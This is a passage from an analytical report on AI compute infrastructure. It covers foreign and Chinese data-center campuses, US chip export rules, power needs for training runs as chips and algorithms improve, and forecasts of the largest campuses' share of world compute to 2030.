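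In the forecast, the United States would keep a little under 70% of the world's compute by the end of the decade, and countries outside the United States, Europe and China would have about 11%, or 41 of 370 GW. Gigawatt-scale projects announced in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil total almost 24 GW. Even if companies built all of them, another 17 GW would have to come from smaller sites or unannounced projects.

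Individual foreign campuses also look small next to the world's total AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025. If that total grew 2.2-fold a year, it would reach 77 million at the end of 2027, and Stargate UAE would hold less than 3% of it at its full one-gigawatt capacity.

A new campus abroad probably does not add to the world's supply of chips. The forecasters believe chipmakers are already producing close to their maximum, so chips that go to France or Abu Dhabi are unavailable in Texas. In an alternative scenario where Europe pursues a much more ambitious policy, its share reaches 15% in 2031. Most of that gain comes from the American share, which falls by about nine percentage points.

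### China

China has the energy for giant campuses but not the chips. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the country's largest. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that it has 170 MW of IT power and the computing power of 81,000 H100 chips. Huawei's campus in Wuhu and VNET's in Bayin Ulanqab are the only other Chinese sites Epoch AI reviewed that are likely to match or slightly exceed it.

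To reach the estimate, Cottier and Bye bought satellite images and counted the cooling units on each building, since the heat a building can shed shows how much power its equipment can use. Four buildings had dense cooling, enough for 286 MW. To see which ones were running, they looked for water vapor above the cooling towers and for the colored streaks that moving fans produce in the images. Three showed signs of operation. They then used Huawei's sales over time to estimate which chips filled the racks, and got about 105,000 Ascend 910C and 8,000 older Ascend 910B chips. A 910C counts as about 0.76 H100e. The 90% confidence interval for the total is 36,000 to 141,000 H100e.

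In early November this was about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. The American campus grew to 1,475,000 H100e later that month, which reduced the share to 5.5%. Colossus 2 has 18 times as much computing capacity because it has 7.3 times as much power and 2.5 times as much computing per megawatt.

Huawei doesn't have enough chips to fill a much larger campus, so the difference in power doesn't necessarily mean that Horinger lacks electricity. By the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910C chips. If it had instead put them all on one campus, they would have provided about 690,000 H100e, less than half of Colossus 2's total. At Horinger's efficiency, they would need about 1.4 GW of IT power, and one of China's largest transmission lines could deliver several times that.

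American export controls limit both the number of chips Huawei can make and their speed. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei produces roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing capacity as Nvidia. The main shortage is in high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to an AI processor. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much of it as Huawei can use, according to Epoch AI. That advantage should shrink to 11 times by 2028 as Chinese production grows, but Nvidia's lead in computing per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly 3-fold to 9-fold over the same period. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing capacity as Nvidia.

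Horinger will therefore grow slowly. Epoch AI expects it to reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028, about a tenth of what Colossus 2 has now. An unconfirmed report says the campus could eventually have 50 buildings, but Huawei would need enough chips to fill them.

China's share of world compute depends heavily on the unit. Europe 2031 puts it at about 11% in gigawatts but only about 5% in H100e, because Chinese chips use more power for the same work. It forecasts that China will reach 15% of the world total in gigawatts by 2031, so China's share of computing capacity would probably be lower.

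### How American export rules steer the map

Nvidia and other American companies design most of the world's advanced AI chips, so the US government can influence where foreign campuses are built and who uses them. A Chinese supplier could weaken that influence, but Shilov reported in September 2026 that Huawei had put off selling its chips abroad (*Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

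The UAE now has the easiest access to advanced American AI chips of any Gulf country. On July 10, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, moved the country into a group with more license exceptions. The group includes NATO countries but not Saudi Arabia or Israel (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). The UAE government, G42 and its affiliate Core42 no longer need licenses for these chips. Neither do American companies operating in the UAE, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

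Under an unusual condition of G42's exemption, G42 and Core42 have to become "U.S. companies" by April 10, 2027, according to Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026). The law firm Steptoe says their approval expires on April 6 unless the bureau acts. Sheikh Tahnoun could keep control if the condition requires only an American legal entity. If it requires American owners, Stargate UAE would disperse compute geographically but do little to disperse its ownership.

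Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, call the change a significant relaxation with an unclear return for the United States. Senator Elizabeth Warren warned that the technology could reach China and raised concerns about Sheikh Tahnoun's reported stake in a Trump family crypto company. Commerce pointed to the UAE's help against Iran and its investments in the United States. A new administration or Congress could reverse the rule, which is a risk for a campus that needs new chips every few years.

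Saudi Arabia did not get the same treatment. An earlier approval, announced in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, let Humain and G42 each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips, or 87,500 H100e at 2.5 H100e per chip. Each company's chips would need about 70 MW if they delivered as much computing per megawatt as Stargate UAE's first buildings. Humain would need many more approvals of that size to build 6 GW.

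Other rules restrict Chinese companies wherever they operate. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. According to Mondaq, the Commerce Department confirmed in May 2026 that the requirement also applies in countries such as Malaysia, Singapore and the UAE. But a Chinese developer could still rent chips owned by someone else.

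A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts such rentals. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, companies now need a license for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule matters most for countries like Malaysia, where data center owners could otherwise serve Chinese developers with Nvidia chips. An owner that can't get a license has to find other customers or build less, and Chinese developers will depend more on domestic sites such as Horinger. The rule is too recent to have had a measurable effect on construction.

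### Why companies build abroad, and what stops them

Cheaper electricity abroad would lower a developer's costs only slightly. Epoch AI estimates that Stargate UAE's full gigawatt would cost $37.9 billion, or $7.6 billion a year over an assumed five years. With 30% overhead, the site would use at most 11.4 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, which would cost about $680 million at an assumed $60 per megawatt-hour. Halving that price would save $340 million, roughly 4% of the yearly cost. A developer gains far more if a foreign site can open a year earlier than an American one.

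Some places can probably offer that. According to Al-Eqtisadiah, Saudi Arabia and the UAE have presented themselves as reliable sources of land and plentiful energy. Europe 2031 identifies potential in Nordic hydropower, French nuclear power and old industrial sites in Germany and Poland that already have gigawatt connections, but leaves open whether European sites would open faster than others.

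Even the UAE's power supply has limits. Zanon (2026) reports in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* that the full 5 GW campus could use the equivalent of a quarter of the country's current power demand.

Gulf governments also have capital to invest as they try to depend less on oil. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, reports that regional funds were discussing whether to join a financing round of $20 to $30 billion. But Gulf capital also helps to build giant campuses in the United States, because the UAE agreed to invest in Stargate's American data centers in return for access to Nvidia's chips.

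National control of data is a more durable reason to build locally. Amazon plans a $5.3 billion cloud region in Saudi Arabia with three groups of data centers, partly to meet rules on keeping data in the country, according to ServerNews' *Саудовскую Аравию превращают в крупный ИИ-хаб* (2026). Europe 2031 adds the strategic argument that foreign companies and governments would hesitate to cut off a continent that hosts a meaningful share of the world's AI compute.

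Keeping citizens' data at home takes less construction than gaining bargaining power. A few racks can run even a very large model, so a country that only wants to keep data at home needs only a modest site and has little reason to build a gigawatt campus. Bargaining power requires enough compute that losing it would hurt the developers who use it.

### Who will use the foreign campuses, and for what

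The first buildings of Stargate UAE will be large enough to train a 2025 frontier model. At 30% of peak 16-bit throughput, their chips, equivalent to 253,000 H100s, would need about 11 weeks to perform the roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used to train Grok 4. At 1 GW the site could handle a much larger run, so its size alone will not limit it to serving users.

The stated plans, however, suggest that these sites will mostly serve models rather than train them. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said that the completed site could connect every government agency and commercial institution in the UAE to the most advanced models. Amazon's Saudi region is for cloud customers. *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM* (Martin, 2026) reports that DataVolt wants to export computing from Neom, which could include training or serving. OpenAI has not announced a frontier training run in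 Abu Dhabi.

OpenAI also has reasons to train outside Abu Dhabi. It already uses larger campuses in Texas and Georgia, and a model under development is one of its most valuable secrets. In a war zone, an attack could stop a training run for months, though OpenAI could keep copies of the model in other countries and lose only chips and time. It would lose less if the site only generated attempts for reinforcement learning, but it would still have to send its newest weights there.

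American companies will have a large role in most of the Gulf's new compute, as users, partners or owners. OpenAI is the expected user in Abu Dhabi, most of Humain's expanded Nvidia deal is for an American customer, and the UAE agreement reserves four-fifths of the imported chips for American companies. American companies could have a smaller role in Europe and India if local companies own the sites, but those local companies would still mostly buy American chips.

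The host governments would still gain some control. The US government can refuse to let G42 buy the next generation of chips, but it can't easily remove those already in Abu Dhabi, where the UAE controls the land, the power supply and the police. A foreign campus with an American owner and an American user therefore gives a second government influence over frontier compute, even if no new developer gains access.

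## Will better chips and algorithms shrink the site a frontier run needs?

Better chips and algorithms affect how large a campus a developer needs, while permits, power lines and export rules limit the size it can get. Chips and algorithms have both improved quickly for years, yet the largest sites have kept growing.

### The power a run needs

The power a training run needs is

$$P = \frac{C}{T \times u \times e},$$

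where $C$ is the run's total FLOP, $T$ its length in seconds, $u$ the share of peak speed the chips achieve (their utilization), and $e$ the peak FLOP per second that the site gets from each watt. Epoch AI's hypothetical run, whose sites would need a very fast network between them, takes 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP over 100 days at 30% utilization. Its hardware reaches 2 × 10²² FLOP per second on 10 GW, or 2 × 10¹² per watt. The formula then gives

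$$\frac{5\times10^{28}}{8.64\times10^{6}\times0.3\times2\times10^{12}}\ \text{W} \approx 9.6\times10^{9}\ \text{W},$$

or about 10 GW.

The value of $e$ covers the whole site, so it is lower than a chip's own rating. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) rates the H100 at 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per second per watt with 16-bit numbers, or about 2.8 × 10¹² with 8-bit numbers. But GPUs use only about 40% of the power in an AI data center, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, so a site full of H100s gets about 1.1 × 10¹² 8-bit FLOP per second from each watt. A 100-day run the size of Grok 4's would need about 175 MW at such a site, and 96 MW with the newer chips in the 10 GW example.

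The table changes one term of the example at a time.

| Change | Power needed |
|---|---|
| None | 9.6 GW |
| One-tenth of the computation | 0.96 GW |
| 270 days instead of 100 | 3.6 GW |
| 50% utilization instead of 30% | 5.8 GW |
| 10% utilization | 29 GW |
| Twice the computing per watt | 4.8 GW |
| 16-bit arithmetic, at half the peak speed | 19 GW |

Some of these savings are available only once. Utilization can't exceed 100%, and Nvidia's two-site test already reached 49%. Switching from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers makes a GB200 chip about twice as fast, so a developer that could train a frontier model entirely in 4 bits would halve the power needed, but it couldn't lower the precision many more times.

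The 10% row is relevant to reinforcement learning, which uses chips less efficiently than pretraining. A reinforcement learning run wouldn't need all 29 GW in one place, because much of the work could happen at other sites.

The formula does not include algorithmic efficiency, the amount of capability a developer gets from a given amount of computing. A better algorithm lowers $C$ only if the developer is content with the same capability. If the developer keeps $C$ the same to get a better model, the site stays as large as before.

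### Power for the largest runs

Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of four- to sixfold. The energy efficiency of leading chips has improved by about 40% a year. Training runs have also become longer, by a factor of 1.4 a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.3 to 1.5, as Epoch AI found. If utilization stays the same, the power for a frontier run grows each year by a factor of

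$$\frac{5}{1.4\times1.4} \approx 2.6.$$

The ends of the two intervals give factors of 1.9 and 3.3. As of 2025, Epoch AI directly estimates that the power required to train frontier models doubles every year. Lower precision could explain part of the difference, since the 40% figure compares chips at 16 bits. Switching once from 16-bit to 8-bit training over five years would add another 15% a year to efficiency and lower the calculated growth to 2.2-fold a year.

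Longer runs can't keep holding down the need for power. Epoch AI expects runs of more than about nine months to be uneconomical, and estimates that developers will reach that length around 2027, with a 90% confidence interval of 2025 to 2029. The reason is that a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. In a simplified case with a fixed budget and finishing date, a run of $T$ years produces useful computing in proportion to

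$$T\,g^{-T},$$

where $g$ is the yearly improvement in what a dollar of training achieves. This is largest when $T = 1/\ln g$. Chip performance per dollar has improved 1.49-fold a year since 2023. If algorithms improve threefold a year, $g$ is about 4.5 and the best length is eight months, close to Epoch AI's limit.

Once runs stop getting longer, power would have to grow 3.6-fold a year for training compute to grow fivefold a year. If power kept doubling each year, training compute would grow 2.8-fold. Faster algorithmic progress could raise the power a run needs. If algorithms improved ninefold a year, the best run length in this calculation would fall below five months, and the developer would need more chips to finish the same computation in less time.

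### Power to reach the same capability again

A developer who only wants to match an existing model benefits from both better chips and better algorithms, but estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. A common figure is threefold a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) illustrates this rate with a model that would have required 10,000 H100s in 2022 and about 1,000 two years later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold a year.

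*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a higher estimate: among models with the best algorithms of their time, the compute needed for a given capability fell about ninefold a year, with estimates ranging from threefold to 40-fold. The paper estimates models' capabilities from their benchmark results and combines them with training compute and release dates. Comparisons within three model families gave results ranging from no improvement to 50-fold.

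Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives a low estimate, with algorithmic efficiency improving about 1.6-fold a year when model size and the amount of data stay fixed. This leaves out the compute a developer can save by balancing the two better. Benchmark results also reflect better data and better training after pretraining, so the estimates differ partly because they measure different things.

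They also differ because the gain from better algorithms depends on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient over ten years, or about 2.7-fold a year. For runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, it finds the gain could be as small as 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware under Moore's law. At the scale of 2023 models, 72% of the measured gain, in logarithmic terms, came from replacing LSTMs, an older type of neural network, with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and data.

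Developers can't make those two changes again, so past averages may overstate future progress. If the gains also keep growing with scale, the companies with the largest runs benefit most. But 10¹⁶ FLOP is about 50 billion times less than Grok 4's training compute, so the result is little help in comparing a 100 MW site with a 1 GW site.

The table shows how much power it would take to repeat a run that needs 1,000 MW today, using the newest chips each time and keeping the length of the run fixed. Chip efficiency improves by 40% a year in every column.

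| Years later | Algorithms improve 1.6-fold a year | 3-fold | 9-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 MW | 1,000 MW | 1,000 MW |
| 1 | 446 MW | 238 MW | 79 MW |
| 2 | 199 MW | 57 MW | 6 MW |
| 3 | 89 MW | 13 MW | 0.5 MW |

In the last column, two or three racks could repeat a gigawatt run after three years. That seems implausible, which is a reason to doubt that the ninefold rate would last that long. But even the slowest rate cuts the power needed by more than half each year.

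A site that keeps its old chips gains only from better algorithms. If these cut the compute a run needs by a factor of three each year, the site could repeat a 1,000 MW run with 333 MW after one year and 111 MW after two.

### Computing capacity per megawatt

Chip choice can matter as much as a year of progress in efficiency. The table shows how much IT power each of the five largest campuses would need for a million H100e, based on Epoch AI's November 2026 estimates.

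| Campus | H100e per megawatt of IT power | IT power for 1 million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene | 1,240 | 809 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 1,210 | 827 MW |
| Colossus 2 | 1,180 | 845 MW |
| Prometheus | 1,140 | 878 MW |
| New Carlisle | 790 | 1,268 MW |

New Carlisle is the exception because it uses Amazon's Trainium chips. In the chip data behind Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, a Trainium2 draws 500 W and counts as about 0.67 H100e. That is 1,350 H100e per megawatt of chip power, slightly less than the H100's 1,430. The other campuses mostly use Nvidia chips newer than the H100.

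Each chip also needs a share of the power for processors, networking and other equipment. If New Carlisle had only Trainium2 chips, its IT power would be about 850 W per chip. If Colossus 2 had only Nvidia chips worth 2.5 H100e each, its IT power would be about 2,110 W per chip. The Nvidia chip would use 2.5 times as much power as the Trainium2 and provide 3.7 times as much computing.

Amazon may accept the higher power use because its chips are cheap. Epoch AI puts a Trainium2 at about $4,000, or $5,900 per H100e. A GB200 rack costs about $3 million, or $16,700 per H100e, though that price includes more than the chips. New Carlisle needs about 0.42 kW more IT power per H100e than Colossus 2. The extra building capacity costs about $5,100 per H100e at $12 million per megawatt, and the extra electricity costs roughly $290 a year at $60 per megawatt-hour and 30% overhead. Trainium can therefore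 be cheaper where a company can get enough power.

Where power is the limit, the same choice leaves a company with a third less computing capacity than it could have. If New Carlisle had as much computing capacity per megawatt as Colossus 2, it would have about 1.23 million H100e instead of 818,000. It would rank second by computing capacity instead of third, without any new power lines.

### Faster progress in running models

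H100e measures peak arithmetic, but how fast a chip can generate text often depends more on its memory. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the example of Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. At half a byte per parameter, the weights take up 500 gigabytes, and a GB200 rack has to read them all each time it produces the next token for a group of users. Its memory can deliver 576 terabytes per second, so each read takes about 0.9 milliseconds.

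The rack also has to read a record of every user's earlier tokens. That record is about 0.28 gigabytes for a text of 8,500 tokens and about 4 gigabytes for one of 128,000. With 120 texts of the longer length, reading the records takes as long as reading the weights. AI agents often work with long texts, such as large codebases. Epoch AI estimates that all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion tokens per second from 8,000-token inputs, but only 500 million from 128,000-token inputs.

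*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index that compares chips by their memory and the communication between them as well as by FLOP per second. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combined this index with chip sales data and found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of peak computing could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

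One year may not be typical, because chip performance per dollar improves in spurts as buyers move to a new generation, according to Epoch AI. But the direction fits Epoch AI's earlier estimate that the world's total memory bandwidth grows 4.1-fold a year and its total computing capacity 3.4-fold.

For a frontier run, this helps with generating text more than with updating the model. In the million-chip reinforcement learning run where 200,000 chips update the model, the other 800,000 generate text. If generation becomes 1.8 times as efficient and updates don't change, the developer needs about 444,000 chips for generation but still needs 200,000 for updates, and those have to stay tightly connected. The run shrinks by more than a third, but all of the reduction is in work that could already have been done at other sites.

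### Do developers spend the savings on larger runs?

The rebound argument holds that developers use efficiency gains to train larger models instead of building smaller sites. A company that halves its power while a competitor keeps its site full will probably end up with the weaker model. Whether power rises depends on how strongly developers respond. If computing grows in proportion to $E^{\varepsilon}$ when efficiency $E$ improves, then power changes as

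$$P \propto E^{\varepsilon-1}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$, developers use the whole gain for more computing and power stays the same. Better efficiency leads to larger sites when $\varepsilon$ is above 1 and smaller ones when it is below 1.

So far, efficiency gains have not reduced the power that frontier training runs draw. As of 2025, that power was doubling every year even though chips were becoming 40% more efficient annually. Developers have also spent the savings from cheaper computing on larger runs. With performance per dollar improving 1.49-fold a year, fivefold annual growth in training compute should raise costs about 3.4-fold a year, close to the 3.5-fold growth that Epoch AI reports.

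It is harder to show that efficiency caused the growth. Chip performance per dollar was nearly flat through mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over. But the computing capacity sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, before those gains, and has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Demand after the release of ChatGPT seems to explain the surge better than cheaper computing. The record is good evidence that efficiency gains haven't been large enough to shrink sites, but much weaker evidence that $\varepsilon$ is above 1.

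Individual training runs may also have started growing more slowly. Epoch AI still lists Grok 4, from 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. One more year of fivefold growth would have brought the record to 2.5 × 10²⁷. Developers keep many training details secret, so someone may have done a run that large. But GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, and most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

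Total compute has kept growing despite these smaller runs. Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter of 2026 was more than 20 times the $433 million that Epoch AI estimates it spent in all of 2023. Developers seem to be putting much of the compute they save through efficiency into experiments, reinforcement learning and customers' requests. This work fills large campuses even though it doesn't need to be in one place.

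### What could break the pattern

Diminishing returns could make larger runs a poor investment. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that capability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, so each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same amount of capability but costs more than the last. GPT-4.5's final run probably cost around $390 million. If costs grew 3.5-fold a year for four more years, a frontier run would cost about $59 billion. Developers will pay that only if each step in capability is worth far more than the last and investors keep funding them.

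A shortage of chips would take effect more slowly. If training compute grows fivefold a year and run length grows 1.4-fold a year, the computing capacity each run occupies grows about 3.6-fold a year, while new capacity grows only 2.5-fold. The largest run would take up a growing share of its developer's chips unless the developer expanded faster than the market. Grok 4 used about a sixth of the chips SpaceXAI had at the end of 2025. Starting from that share, a run would need all of its developer's chips after about five years.

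The supply of new chips may also grow more slowly. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) identifies high-bandwidth memory as the bottleneck in making AI hardware. Growth in new capacity appears to have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI finds that the slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

A chip shortage wouldn't necessarily make the largest site smaller, because a developer short of chips might gather the ones it has on its best campus. But a shortage would stop the developer from adding chips each time they become more efficient, so the power its largest run needs would grow more slowly or fall.

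A legal limit on training compute would have a more predictable effect. With $C$ fixed, a run that needs 10 GW today would need about 7 GW after one year and 5 GW after two from chip improvements alone. Better algorithms could continue to improve the resulting models. If the law instead limited the power of each site, a developer could keep the run as large as before and divide it among several linked campuses.

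### Repeating last year's frontier and leading this year's

Efficiency gains may let more developers repeat what only the leaders could do a year or two earlier, and they may also shrink the site needed for the newest frontier run. The evidence for the first effect is much stronger.

If algorithms improve threefold a year and chips by 40%, a run that needs 1 GW in 2026 would need 57 MW to repeat in 2028 on new chips, or 111 MW on chips from 2026. Many of the 94 sites that Epoch AI tracked outside the five largest in November 2026 would be large enough for that, at least with new chips, because they average about 120 MW of IT power. But if the power for the newest frontier run doubled each year, that run would need 4 GW in 2028, and fewer sites could host it.

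Developers with less compute catch up quickly. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the cybersecurity abilities of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Anyone can download and run such a model, including people who could never train one.

Efficiency probably explains only part of that short delay. Z.ai's annualized spending on R&D compute in the first half of 2025 was about one-eleventh of Anthropic's spending that year. If algorithms improve threefold a year and chip performance per dollar improves 1.49-fold, making up that difference takes about 19 months. Z.ai may have expanded quickly after mid-2025 or learned from other companies' published methods and models. The comparison is rough because it relates a company's whole research budget to its results on one set of tests.

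Oversight gets harder as smaller sites become able to repeat a given run, even if the frontier stays on a few campuses. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that a government looking for training runs that reach a particular capability has to monitor more and more compute over time. If inspectors began with sites of 1 GW or more, after two years at these rates they would have to include sites as small as about 57 MW to catch the same kind of run.

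## What do forecasts to 2030 imply for the largest campuses?

The largest campus can grow every year and still hold a smaller share of the world's AI compute if the total grows faster. If the campus grows by a factor of $g_{\text{site}}$ each year and world capacity by a factor of $g_{\text{world}}$, the campus's share is multiplied by $g_{\text{site}}/g_{\text{world}}$ each year. Epoch AI has estimated both rates, but whether the share rises or falls depends on small differences in how one measures them.

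### The record site and the world total

In June 2026 Epoch AI fitted an exponential trend to the capacities of the sites that had held the record for computing capacity since August 2024. The record had grown about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. The sample is small and each capacity is an estimate, so Epoch AI also ran 1,000 simulations with random errors in the data. In 90% of them the growth rate was between 2.3- and 5.1-fold a year.

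Sales of AI chips have grown more slowly than the largest site. In October, Epoch AI found that the computing capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If total capacity grew at that rate and the largest site grew 3.3-fold a year, the site's share would rise by about 30% a year (3.3 / 2.5 = 1.32).

Total capacity has grown faster than that, by about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 according to Epoch AI, and at that rate the largest site's share would stay the same. But that average includes the surge of 2023, and growth in the total should soon slow to the growth rate of sales. By the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e, roughly three times the total a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Sales in 2025 were therefore about 13 million. If annual sales grow 2.5-fold a year, they will reach 33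 million in 2026 and 83 million in 2027, and the total will grow 2.7-fold in the first year and 2.6-fold in the second. So 30% a year is a fair estimate of how fast the largest site's share will grow if both trends continue.

The largest site's share has changed less smoothly in the past. At the end of 2024, Colossus 1 had about 1.9% of the H100e in operation, but seven weeks later the site doubled in size and its share jumped to about 3.3%. At the end of 2025, New Carlisle had about 470,000 of roughly 16 million H100e, or 2.9%. If the total has since grown 2.5-fold a year, Colossus 2 had about 4.0% in late November 2026. The largest site's share has probably risen since early 2025, but by less, and less steadily, than year-end figures suggest.

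### Planned sites to 2028

Construction plans imply a different result from the trend. In its June dataset, Epoch AI projected that the capacity of the largest campus would rise from 1.1 million H100e at Colossus 2 in July 2026 to 3.7 million at Hyperion, Meta's campus in Louisiana, in January 2028. That is a doubling every ten months, or 2.2-fold growth a year. With world capacity growing 2.5-fold a year, the largest campus's share would fall by about 10% a year.

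Epoch AI has since revised its figures for several of these sites. The table uses the latest figures to show the largest site at each date and the share of world capacity it would have if that capacity grew 2.5-fold a year from 16 million H100e at the end of 2025.

| Date | Largest known site | H100e | IT power (MW) | Share of world compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 (Tennessee) | 1.48 million | 1,246 | 4.0% |
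| February 2027 | Colossus 2 | 1.82 million | 1,531 | 4.0% |
| November 2027 | Cedar Rapids (Iowa) | 2.25 million | 1,133 | 2.5% |
| May 2028 | Fairwater Wisconsin | 4.53 million | 2,263 | 3.2% |
| End of 2028 | Stargate New Mexico | 5.10 million | 1,750 | 2.0% |
| End of 2029 | Hyperion (Louisiana) | 5.24 million | 2,064 | 0.8% |

On these figures, the record in January 2028 would be 2.25 million H100e instead of 3.7 million. From July 2026 to that date, it would double only every 17 months, and the share would fall by about a third a year. If the period ended four months later, when Fairwater Wisconsin would open its new buildings, the doubling time would be 11 months. Any growth rate based on planned sites therefore depends heavily on the end date chosen.

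Better chips account for much of the planned growth. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects about 2,900 H100e per megawatt of IT power, compared with 1,180 at Colossus 2 today. The New Mexico campus would have 3.5 times the computing capacity of Colossus 2 with only 1.4 times the power. Its power will come from up to 2.45 GW of on-site fuel cells, one of the largest such systems in the world.

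The share of the five largest sites also depends on the world total. At the end of 2028, the five largest are projected to be New Mexico, Wisconsin, a Stargate site in Michigan with 2.9 million H100e, Hyperion with 2.8 million, and Cedar Rapids. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* gives the Michigan figure. Together they would have 17.6 million H100e, or 7% of a world total of 250 million, compared with roughly 13% for the top five today. But if world capacity only doubled each year, the total would be 128 million and the five would have about 14%. Under these plans, the top five's share would fall only if chip production keeps growing more than twofold a year.

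### Why the trend and the plans differ

Delays are one reason. The June dataset included projections for the rest of 2026, and enough time has passed to check the largest.

| Site | Projection in June 2026 | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1.1 million H100e on July 1 | 1.1 million by mid-June |
| Stargate Abilene | 1.0 million on November 1 | 1.0 million on November 1 |
| New Carlisle | 820,000 on June 21 | 818,000 on October 19 |
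| Prometheus | 1.0 million on October 1 | 770,000 in late November |
| Cedar Rapids | 990,000 on November 15 | None in late October; 510,000 expected by December 31 |

Two sites were on time, one was four months late, and two fell well short. The dates for Abilene and New Carlisle come from Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, which automatically logs changes to the dataset, so they may partly be based on estimated opening dates rather than direct observation.

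The record stayed on trend despite these delays. Epoch AI's June trend line passes through about 1.4 million H100e in late November 2026, and Colossus 2 had 1.475 million. Only one site has to do well to set a record. If the New Mexico and Wisconsin campuses each had an independent 50% chance of opening on time at full size, there would be a 75% chance that at least one of them did.

That protection is weak for early 2028, because few sites were going to be large enough. The trend line reaches 5.2 million H100e on January 1, 2028, with a 90% prediction interval of roughly 3.6 to 7.6 million. In June, Hyperion's projected 3.7 million was just inside that range, and Epoch AI expected the record to return to trend around the start of 2028. The current projection of 2.25 million is far below the range.

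The two sites that were expected to restore the trend have fallen short of earlier forecasts for different reasons. At the end of October, Epoch AI cut its projection for the completed Cedar Rapids site, which Meta may own and use, from 3.67 to 2.25 million H100e. It now expects a mix of Nvidia's B300 chips and next-generation Rubin chips, with fewer Rubin chips than before. Epoch AI's *QTS Cedar Rapids* still gives November 2027 as the expected opening date for the last buildings.

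Some of Hyperion's buildings are nearly ready, but the campus doesn't have enough power. By September 2026 three of its nine buildings were complete, and their cooling equipment was almost ready. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* ties the opening to gas turbines that the utility Entergy expects to finish by the end of 2028, with another plant following in 2029. Early in November Epoch AI forecast 1,632 MW for 2028. Three weeks later it had lowered that figure to 1,117 MW and raised the campus's final size to 2,064 MW. Meta could perhaps open some buildings earlier with other power, so the site may grow more gradually than a single opening date suggests.

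The other reason is that nobody outside the companies knows about some sites yet. Epoch AI includes a planned data center only once construction has started and the project has a significant chance of completion, which limits most of its coverage to the next two or three years. The largest sites can go from empty land to operation in under two years. Construction has therefore probably started on a campus that opens in January 2028, and Epoch AI is likely to have found it, but the site of a campus that opens in 2030 may still be empty land. The plans are better evidence than the trend for early 2028, but they provide almost no evidence about 2030, and Hyperion's 0.8% share in the table is mostly a sign that the list of known sites doesn't extend that far.

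Known sites can change quickly too. Satellite images from May 2026 show that Microsoft had replaced the original layout for the next part of its Wisconsin campus with a nine-building design that would add 3.6 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* assumes the buildings take two years to build on average and gives all nine the same opening date, May 13, 2028. Some will probably open before others.

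Giant data centers in general will probably use much less power than companies have planned. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) predicts that companies will build half of the proposed data centers above 100 MW, and that half of those will reach their planned power. It concludes that 25% of the planned power will be in use. That figure leaves out the power used by sites that are built but fall short of their plans. If those sites reached half their planned power, the total would be 37.5%. The 25% figure is also too low for Epoch AI's list, which excludes proposals that have not started construction.

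### How much of the world's compute frontier developers use

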